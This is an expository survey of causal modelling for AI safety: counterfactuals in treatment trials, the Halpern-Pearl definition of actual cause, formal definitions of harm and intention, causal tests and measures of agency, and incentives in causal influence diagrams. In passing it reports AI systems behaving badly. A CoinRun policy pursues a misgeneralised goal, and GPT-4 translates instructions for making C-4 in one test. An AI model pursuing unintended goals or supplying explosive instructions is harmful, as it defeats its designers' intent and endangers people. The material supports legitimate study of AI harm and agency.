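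This argument applies to some counterfactuals more than others. A trial can measure the effect of treatment on the treated, which compares what happened to the patients whom doctors chose to treat with what would have happened to the same group without treatment. In the files, 80% of these patients were severely ill, so without treatment their recovery rate would have been 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. Their actual rate was 0.58, so the effect was 18 percentage points, compared with 15 for the whole hospital. Researchers could check this by asking doctors whom they would treat and then tossing a coin to decide whether each of those patients is treated. Trials cannot show how the outcomes with and without treatment are paired within one patient.

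In a civil case, a court may have to decide whether an injury would probably have happened anyway. Suppose the outcome in the trial is survival rather than recovery, and a patient died after treatment. If everyone in the trial population receives treatment, 300 of every 1,000 patients die, and between 0 and 300 of them would have survived without it. If the trial also recorded severity, its data would lower that maximum to 200, so the probability that the treatment killed a patient of unknown severity who died after receiving it is at most 0.67. The trial alone cannot establish that the treatment probably killed her.

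In other cases, the limits are enough to answer the question. A mildly ill patient who recovered after treatment might claim that she probably owed her recovery to it. The probability that she did is at most 0.22, so the data count strongly against her claim even though they don't determine the exact probability. Pearl gives a similar example in which a court asks what share of a company's employees owe their jobs to sex discrimination.

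Counterfactuals can also matter for decisions if the hospital cares about more than the number of recoveries. Suppose it considers causing a death twice as bad as failing to prevent one. In the first column of the table, treating everyone saves 150 patients and kills nobody, so the hospital should do it. In the second column, the treatment saves 450 patients but kills 300 who would otherwise have lived. Counting each of those deaths twice gives a loss of 600 against a gain of 450, so the hospital should not treat everyone.

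A defender of Dawid could reply that such a hospital bases its decision on something it can never observe. That is a reason to use the upper and lower limits instead of a single estimate. In the worst case consistent with the trial, treating everyone is still justified if the hospital counts a death it causes as less than 1.5 times as bad as a death it fails to prevent. Once the trial records severity, the worst case is 350 patients saved and 200 killed, so the threshold rises to 1.75.

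## Actual causation, harm and intention

A court often cannot find out what would have happened to a patient without treatment. Even if it knew every equation and background term, it would still need a definition of an actual cause, which is an event that brought about an outcome in one particular case, and the most obvious definition fails.

### The but-for test

Under the common law's but-for test, one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened but for the first. Hitchcock (2021) writes in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that this test was known to be inadequate by 1925. The usual counterexamples involve two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle and never miss.

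- **Preemption:** both children throw, and Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered it a moment later.
- **Overdetermination:** both stones hit the bottle at the same moment, and either would have been enough.

In the first case, people say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. In the second, most people say that both throws were causes. Neither throw passes the but-for test in either case, because the bottle would have broken without it. Any system with a backup can produce preemption, including a neural network in which one component takes over when researchers disable another.

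In 1973, David Lewis tried to repair the but-for test by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain passes the test with respect to the next. This helps if Billy throws only when he sees that Suzy hasn't. Her throw put a stone in the air, and if that stone had vanished in flight, the bottle would have survived, because Billy had already decided not to throw. But the rule also identifies implausible causes. Suppose Suzy throws a stone at a window and Billy jumps up and blocks it. He would not have blocked the stone if she hadn't thrown it, and the window would have broken if he hadn't blocked it. Lewis's rule therefore implies that Suzy's throw caused the window to stay intact. The rule also doesn't help with overdetermination.

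### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition based on structural causal models in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. Let X stand for one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

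- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, such that if we hold W at its actual values and set X to some other value x′, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

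To apply the definition to preemption, we need variables for whose stone hits the bottle as well as for who throws. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Only Suzy's stone hits, and the bottle shatters. To test Suzy's throw, we hold "Billy hits" at its actual value, 0, and suppose that she does not throw. Nothing then hits the bottle, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we suppose that he does not throw. Suzy's stone still hits, and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

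In the overdetermination case, both children throw, and either throw alone would shatter the bottle. The bottle still shatters if we remove one throw, whatever we hold fixed, but not if we remove both. The cause is therefore the pair of throws, and each throw is only part of it. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition.

In another of his examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. What counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them. If it takes 120 kilograms, each company's dumping is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, A's dumping is the only cause, although courts would typically want to hold B partly responsible too.

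The 2001 definition allowed the variables in W to take values they never actually had. Suppose one person loads a gun that nobody fires, and someone else shoots and kills a prisoner with a second gun. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because the variables could be set so that the first gun was fired and the second was not. Holding variables only at their actual values rules this out.

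The result still depends on which variables the model contains. If we leave out the two variables for who hits the bottle, the equations for preemption are the same as those for overdetermination, and Suzy's throw becomes only part of a cause. Hitchcock notes that the stories used to test such definitions don't come with a preferred model, and he leaves open what makes a model the right one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is correct, so he tests his against examples.

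### Appealing to what is normal

In one of those examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because he sees this, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The employer drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the employer dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival. Most people disagree, since the antidote only neutralised a threat that it had provoked.

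Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that structural equations alone are not enough and added a theory of what normally happens, which he called defaults. In Halpern and Hitchcock's later version, a modeller ranks possible situations by how normal they are. A situation can show that something is a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The situation in which the assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote contradicts the story, so it does not count, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

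Schumacher objected in 2014 that the actual situation is sometimes the abnormal one. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and both tracks are blocked. Under the earlier definitions, her action caused the train not to arrive, because it would have arrived if the left track had been clear and she had left the switch alone. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the appeal to normality does not rule out this comparison. The 2015 definition avoids the problem by keeping the left track blocked, as it actually was.

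The appeal to normality has another problem, which the 2015 definition does not solve. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of a situation in which she does not throw and Billy's accurate stone fails to hit an intact bottle. That situation breaks one of the model's equations, just as the unprovoked poisoning does. To keep the right answer in both cases, the modeller has to rank Billy's miss as normal enough and the poisoning as too abnormal. The equations do not determine this ranking, so two people who agree about every mechanism could still disagree about the cause.

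### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

To avoid causing harm, an artificial agent needs a definition of harm it can apply before it acts. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why outcome statistics are not enough to identify it. In their example, half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so the recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so its recovery rate is also 0.8.

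The table divides 100 patients by what would happen to them with and without each treatment. The figures for treatment 2 are based on the assumption that it is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and patients who would have died without it.

| Type of patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50 | 40 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 30 | 40 |
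| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Dies either way | 20 | 10 |

A trial would find 80 recoveries with either treatment and 50 without. As in the hospital's trial, these totals do not show how many patients belong to each type. Telling the treatments apart therefore requires knowing something about how they work, such as that treatment 1 never kills anyone.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, here giving no treatment. The harm to a patient is how much higher her utility would have been under the default action, or zero if it would not have been higher. When her outcome under the default action is uncertain, they average over the possibilities using a structural causal model. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit, defined in the same way for gains, is 0.3 for treatment 1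 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 for both, which is how much each treatment raises the recovery rate above the untreated rate of 0.5. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments.

To make the agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is a positive number. Treatment 1 is still worth 0.8, but treatment 2 is now worth 0.8 − 0.1λ.

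Penalising deaths that follow treatment 2 gives the same result until the mechanisms change. Suppose that in a new population the treatments exchange roles, so that treatment 1 kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 never kills. All the recovery rates stay at 0.8, so an agent with the old penalty still chooses treatment 1, and retraining it on new outcome data would not help. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Given mild conditions on the patient's preferences, some change in how actions produce outcomes will make the agent's best policy under that objective needlessly harmful. Their proof does not establish how likely such a change is.

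"Counterfactual Harm" also applies its measure to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that gave the largest average improvement, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which cannot be tested with the trial data.

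### Default actions or default utilities

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that comparing an action with a default action can miss harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the comparison shows no harm.

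Their own definition uses a default utility, which is the level of well-being that a person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** The person's actual utility is below the default.
- **H2:** Taking this action rather than some alternative was an actual cause of the person's getting this outcome rather than a better one.

The action strictly harms the person if it also meets a third:

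- **H3:** The alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome.

H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he might have been, but Batman has not harmed him, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. If Batman had bought him clubs every year, the default would be higher, and keeping them would be a harm.

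H2 uses the 2015 definition of causation, so it can identify harm in cases of preemption. Treatment 2 kills 20 of every 100 patients, ten of whom would have died of the disease anyway. The simple measure from Richens and colleagues counts harm only to the other ten. If the default utility is that of surviving, the definition from Beckers and colleagues counts all 20, because these patients would have survived without the treatment if we hold fixed that the disease did not kill them. Richens and colleagues can get the same result with a more complex measure that follows particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it gives no rule for choosing the paths.

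The third condition matters when a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob, less severely than the collision would have. Suppose the utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the car. If we hold fixed that the cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt without the steering. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him, assuming that he could expect to arrive uninjured. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have led to the collision. Bob might reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both obstacles. If this option is added to the model and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The disagreement is therefore about which options the car had, and the definition does not settle it.

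Adding options can also produce doubtful results. If the default is survival, choosing treatment 1 strictly harms a patient whom it fails to save but treatment 2 would have cured. Setting a lower default for patients who would have died untreated avoids this, but it also stops counting the ten preempted deaths as harm from treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute for many machine-learning models, including their drug model, which has a continuous range of doses. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), uses the same contrastive definition of causation to quantify harm.

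### Intended effects and side effects

Judgements of responsibility also depend on what an agent believed and wanted. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) base blame on how much an action raised the probability of an outcome compared with an alternative, and reduce it if the alternative would have been burdensome. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would lower one person's risk of death to 0.2 but would not help the other five. If pulling the lever is no burden, someone who fails to pull it has a degree of blame of 0.8 for the first person's death and none for the other five. By this measure, a doctor who gives treatment 2 deserves no blame for a patient's death, because neither treatment 1 nor withholding treatment would have made death less likely.

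They define intention by asking what would make an action pointless. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a variable if that variable belongs to a set with two properties:

- If the variables in the set were guaranteed to take the values that *a* would give them, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent.
- No smaller part of the set has the first property.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him and the garage 20, and he does not care about the car. He gains 80 by burning the garage and 0 by leaving it alone. If the payment were guaranteed either way, he would leave the garage alone and gain 100, so he intends to get the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed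 either way, he would still start the fire, because his payoffs would not change. The loss of the car is therefore a foreseen side effect. Some legal rules also count almost certain side effects as intended, but this definition deliberately excludes them.

The definition refers to sets because an agent may have several reasons. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other. The bomb would be pointless only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

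As with causation, whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends the trolley to hit him but does not intend him to die. If one variable represents both, the person intends his death.

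To decide which value of a variable an agent intends, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner select the best one that the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues showed that this can select the wrong outcome. Suppose a video recommendation system gets its highest score when a user falls asleep with the app running, but the system cannot influence whether that happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition implies that the system intends the user to fall asleep, and that it does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations do produce. Ward and colleagues instead suppose that an outcome is guaranteed only in particular circumstances, given by the values of the background terms, and look for the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances that would make another policy just as good. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual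 cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Their graphical test for a possible intention is the same as a test for one kind of incentive.

Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, they also propose a behavioural test, which involves guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. The two definitions agree if the system responds optimally to every change in its environment and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

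They applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One system had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the system still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A system trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

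Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user an ambulance. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

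The test gave an absurd result in a third example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. More plausibly, the extra sentence drew attention to the danger of the request. The test requires a change that, like Woodward's interventions, guarantees the outcome and leaves everything else alone, but adding a sentence to a prompt can easily change several things at once.

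## A causal test for whether a system is an agent

The definitions of harm and intention start from a model in which someone has already marked which variables an agent chooses and what it is trying to achieve. Marking these is easy for Bob and his garage, but harder for a neural network or a training system with several interacting parts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to identify them by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

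A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe completely does not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Changes an agent can adapt to

An ordinary intervention leaves the other equations in a model unchanged, but an agent may respond to the intervention by changing its own equation. If the hospital's drug stopped working and the doctors noticed, they would prescribe it less often, so a change in the equation for recovery would change the equation for treatment. This is one form of the dependence between mechanisms that Cartwright described.

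A mechanised causal model represents such dependence by adding a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. The mechanism variable specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. In the hospital, M_T is the doctors' policy for treatment, and M_R is the set of recovery rates for each combination of severity and treatment. An arrow from M_R to M_T means that the doctors' policy responds to how well the treatment works. Ordinary variables cannot form cycles, but mechanism variables can, as when two firms each set prices in response to the other's pricing policy.

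The model allows interventions on ordinary variables and on mechanisms. If a pharmacist secretly swaps one patient's pills, that is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the doctors' policy cannot respond because it is already in place. If the manufacturer changes the drug permanently and the doctors see the results, that is an intervention on a mechanism, and the doctors can adapt. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference using a repeated game. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, including the rounds from which the agent learns, while an intervention on an ordinary variable applies in a single round after the agent has finished learning.

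### A mouse on the ice

In the main example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. Its chances of success are

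- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The table shows what happens if an experimenter changes the ice, the usual place of the cheese, or both.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
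| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that learns about the changes goes right in the first and last cases and left in the other two. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would be just as successful in the first case, but the test would detect that it keeps going right in the second and third. The experimenter should change one mechanism at a time because the two mice behave alike when both mechanisms change together, as in the last row.

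### From experiments to decisions and goals

The full procedure starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms, without any labels for decisions or goals.

1. **Find the arrows.** For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. **Find the terminal arrows.** An arrow from M_W to M_V is terminal if it passes two further tests. M_V must still respond to M_W when W has no effect on any other variable, and it must stop responding when V has no effect on any other variable.
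3. **Label the variables.** For each terminal arrow from M_W to M_V, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the first step finds arrows to M_D from both M_X (the ice) and M_U (the location of the cheese). The arrow from M_U is terminal because U affects nothing else in the model, so the first test changes nothing, and because the mouse would have no reason to respond to the location of the cheese if its choice no longer affected its position. The arrow from M_X fails the first test because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the cheese as the goal and the position as only a means to it.

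Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct labels under five assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change in a mechanism, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. They also assume that only decisions have terminal arrows pointing to their mechanisms. This makes the theorem less impressive than it sounds, because it assumes that only agents adapt in this way.

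The procedure can also fail to separate agents. If a person and a robot assistant share one utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose an engineer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if she leaves out only the readings, it becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

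### Thermostats and trained networks

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling machine, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling machine, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

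They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Suppose the hospital's system has learned to treat everyone, because the recovery rate is 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without it, and its policy is then frozen. If a change in the drug lowers the recovery rate with treatment to 0.40, the frozen policy will keep treating everyone. Retraining the system with the new drug would produce a policy that withholds it. So the training process, rather than the frozen policy, adapts to the effects of treatment.

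This reasonably explains why the policy suits its original environment. It also means that two identical objects can differ in status because of their histories. No agent is involved when a rock rolls into a pipe, but a plumber who chose an identical rock to fit the pipe would have chosen a larger one if the pipe were wider.

The distinction is less useful as a guide to safety. The frozen hospital policy is dangerous because it fails the test and keeps giving patients a harmful drug. The goal of the training process also does not always describe what the trained policy does. In the CoinRun experiments, varying the coin's position in training produced a different policy, so the training process responded to where the coin was. But someone who assumed that the policy trained only with coins at the far right had the goal of getting the coin would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

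A language model's parameters are usually fixed after training too, but its behaviour can adapt to its context, the text it is currently processing. Suppose a model recommends treatments one patient at a time, with the results so far in its context, and stops recommending a drug that has begun to do harm. Whether its policy has changed depends on how we define a policy. The policy is the same if it is a rule that maps every possible context to an action, but it has changed if it is the rule the model applies to the next patient, given what it has seen so far.

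The second description fits the definition better. Kenton and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the payoffs. They count it as an agent because its rule for the second choice depends on the result of the first, although its program presumably stays the same. Under the first description, even a mouse might fail the test, because we could treat all its experience as one long observation.

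A language model that adapts in this way is therefore an agent with respect to changes it can learn about from its context. The same model might ignore other changes, such as a gradual shift in which patients the hospital admits, so it could be an agent in one task and resemble the thermostat in another.

### Does the system know about the change?

The most serious practical difficulty is that the test works only if the system can find out about the intervention. A mouse that does not know someone has moved the cheese will keep going right, just like the clockwork mouse. So a system that fails to adapt may not be an agent, or it may only have lacked information or time to learn.

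An experimenter can usually tell a person about a change. A mouse has to learn about it through repeated trials, and Kenton and colleagues note that a fully precise result would require infinitely many. The frozen hospital policy can respond only if someone retrains it. Deciding whether retraining is a fair way to inform the system is the same as deciding whether the training process is part of the system. The experimenter has to decide this before running the experiment, because the experiment cannot settle it.

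*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the mathematics to cases where some agents know about an intervention before choosing a policy and others do not. Earlier work had assumed that either every agent or no agent knew. In one of the paper's examples, a firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. If the firm cannot tell applicants apart and half are hard-working, it expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 from hiring an applicant and −0.5 from rejecting one. If the hard-working share falls to a fifth, it expects −1 from hiring and −0.2 from rejecting. A firm that knows about the change stops hiring, while an uninformed firm keeps hiring and would appear not to be an agent.

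An experimenter can tell a language model about a change by adding a sentence to the prompt, but that sentence may also affect the model's behavior in other ways, as when GPT-4 refused to translate the text about explosives. Letting the model observe the changed results for itself would be more convincing. If a policy adapts only through retraining, testing it takes a lot of compute for large systems, because each intervention requires another training run. Kenton and colleagues think their method is most promising to automate where experiments are easy to run, such as in software simulations. They also use it for thought experiments about systems whose design is known.

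### Agency as prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed another criterion, which he called the intentional stance. In his view, we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues say their definition could be read as a more precise version of this idea or as an alternative to it.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalised the idea differently in 2018. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, an agent is a system whose behaviour we can describe more briefly by stating its objective. They object that a choice between left and right is already so short to describe that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. They also object that the definition may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

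MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a particular goal with some level of skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random. To avoid unnecessary assumptions, the first prediction uses the most random policy that achieves a given level of success. The measure uses whichever level predicts the behaviour best. With one decision and n possible actions,

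MEG = average of log P(action | goal, skill) − log(1/n),

where the average is over the system's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal also gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, this prediction's average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a prediction that the mouse moves at random. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always moved away from it would also get 0.69, because the measure detects systematic avoidance as well as pursuit.

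The score depends on how much evidence the task can provide. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one side. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the best policy for reaching it scored lower, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to.

MEG can also give a high score to accidental success. Suppose the rock could have been any of ten sizes and only its actual size blocks the pipe. Treating its size as the decision gives a score of log 10 = 2.30, the highest possible. A frozen policy can score highly too. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour only in familiar conditions, and suggest that interventions like those in the adaptation test could distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

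The choice of variables also matters for this measure. If we allow any goal that concerns the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always suppose that its goal was to do exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. In their view, a measurement describes how well a modelling framework fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

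Experiments can settle some of these questions. Replacing the cheese with yellow wax would help to show whether the mouse is seeking cheese or yellow things. But new distinctions are always possible, so no series of experiments could identify the goal completely. The thermometer example supports Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that the modeller's choices matter. However, once the modeller has chosen the variables and interventions, a prediction about whether the mouse will change direction is factually right or wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

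### When a group is an agent

The parts of a system may pursue different goals from the whole. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a component called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, called the actor, chooses the action with the highest estimate. The critic is trained to make accurate estimates and the actor to follow them. Neither is trained to maximise the actual reward, but the combined system tends to choose actions that bring high rewards.

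Kenton and colleagues found two agents in this system and suggested that a less detailed model could represent it as a single agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that this simpler description, in which one agent chooses actions to maximise the reward, is valid. They use causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model gives the same results for interventions as a more detailed one.

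Any object behaves optimally if its supposed utility is the same whatever happens, so a rock could count as an agent that is indifferent to everything. The definition excludes this trivial case by requiring that a non-trivial agent also behave differently in at least two situations that differ in their mechanisms.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms that make up its decision ever respond to changes in other mechanisms. The proof assumes that the simpler model preserves all the information on which the group's decision depends, and that every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model. The result could apply to a group of frozen policies, but not to language models that adapt to one another in context.

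To measure how closely a group resembles a single agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens voted on how much their country should pollute, and the interventions changed how much individual citizens valued pollution. They then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with its own utility function. The table compares the average error of these predictions, summed over the countries, with the error of a baseline that ignored the interventions.

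| Voting method | Error, country as agent | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for the effect of their vote on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95% under the first method and 89% under the second, but increased it by 9% under the third. Some of the error under the third method is probably unavoidable, since nobody can predict which citizen will be chosen. The reductions may be partly due to the simulation giving countries and citizens utility functions of the same mathematical form.

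## Causal influence diagrams, incentives and honest reporting

Once a modeller knows which variables are decisions and which are utilities, she can work out what an agent would gain by learning or changing the others. Much of the answer depends only on the diagram's arrows, so she can often find it before anyone builds the system.

### Reading a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also represents an agent's choices and goals. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, divide its variables into three kinds:

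- **Decision nodes** are the variables that the agent sets.
- **Utility nodes** are quantities whose expected total the agent maximises. No arrows lead out of them.
- **Structure nodes** are all the other variables.

An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes the variable at the other end before it chooses. A decision node has no equation until the agent selects a policy. The policy supplies the equation, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model.

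For the hospital's system, treatment is the decision, and recovery is the utility, which the system aims for. The arrows are the same as in the hospital's causal graph. The system sees how ill a patient is and decides whether to treat her, and both her illness and the treatment affect whether she recovers. Without the arrow from severity to treatment, the diagram would describe a system that chooses without knowing severity. Mishra and colleagues use a version for several agents, called a causal game, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities.

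### When information has value

A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. In the original hospital, severity has no such value. Treatment helps both severe and mild cases, so the best policy is to treat everyone whether or not the system observes severity.

Suppose instead that mildly ill patients recover with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.8 if not. Treating everyone then gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60, and treating nobody gives 0.55. A system that sees severity can treat only the severe cases and achieve 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so the information is worth 0.05.

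A causal influence diagram can show that observing a variable has no value for a decision, but it cannot show that observing it has value, because that also depends on the model's parameters. The test adds an arrow from the variable to the decision and checks whether the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate the variable from every utility that the decision affects. If they do, observing the variable has no value under any parameters. Otherwise, it has value in at least one model with that graph. For example, a nurse's triage score that depends only on severity has no value to a system that already observes severity, but it may help one that does not. The test covers only variables that the decision does not influence, because otherwise the added arrow would create a cycle.

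A useful observation can make an agent respond to something its designers wanted it to ignore. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school they attended, the school affects their grades, and gender affects neither. An optimal predictor ignores gender but uses the school, so there is a response incentive on race, meaning that a change in an applicant's race could change her predicted grade. Race has no value of information, because it affects grades only through the school, which the predictor already observes. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the response incentive but makes the predictions less accurate.

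### When control has value

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing that variable's equation. This is possible in a graph if a directed path leads from the variable to a utility after we delete the arrows from worthless observations into the decision. In the hospital, severity has value of control, since more patients would recover if all of them were mildly ill. The triage score has none for a system that sees severity, because the score could affect recovery only through the system's decision, and the system has no reason to use it.

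Value of control is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour because it can be high for variables the agent cannot influence, such as how ill a patient was before treatment. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) argues that an incentive should help predict what an agent does, and so should apply only to variables the agent can influence.

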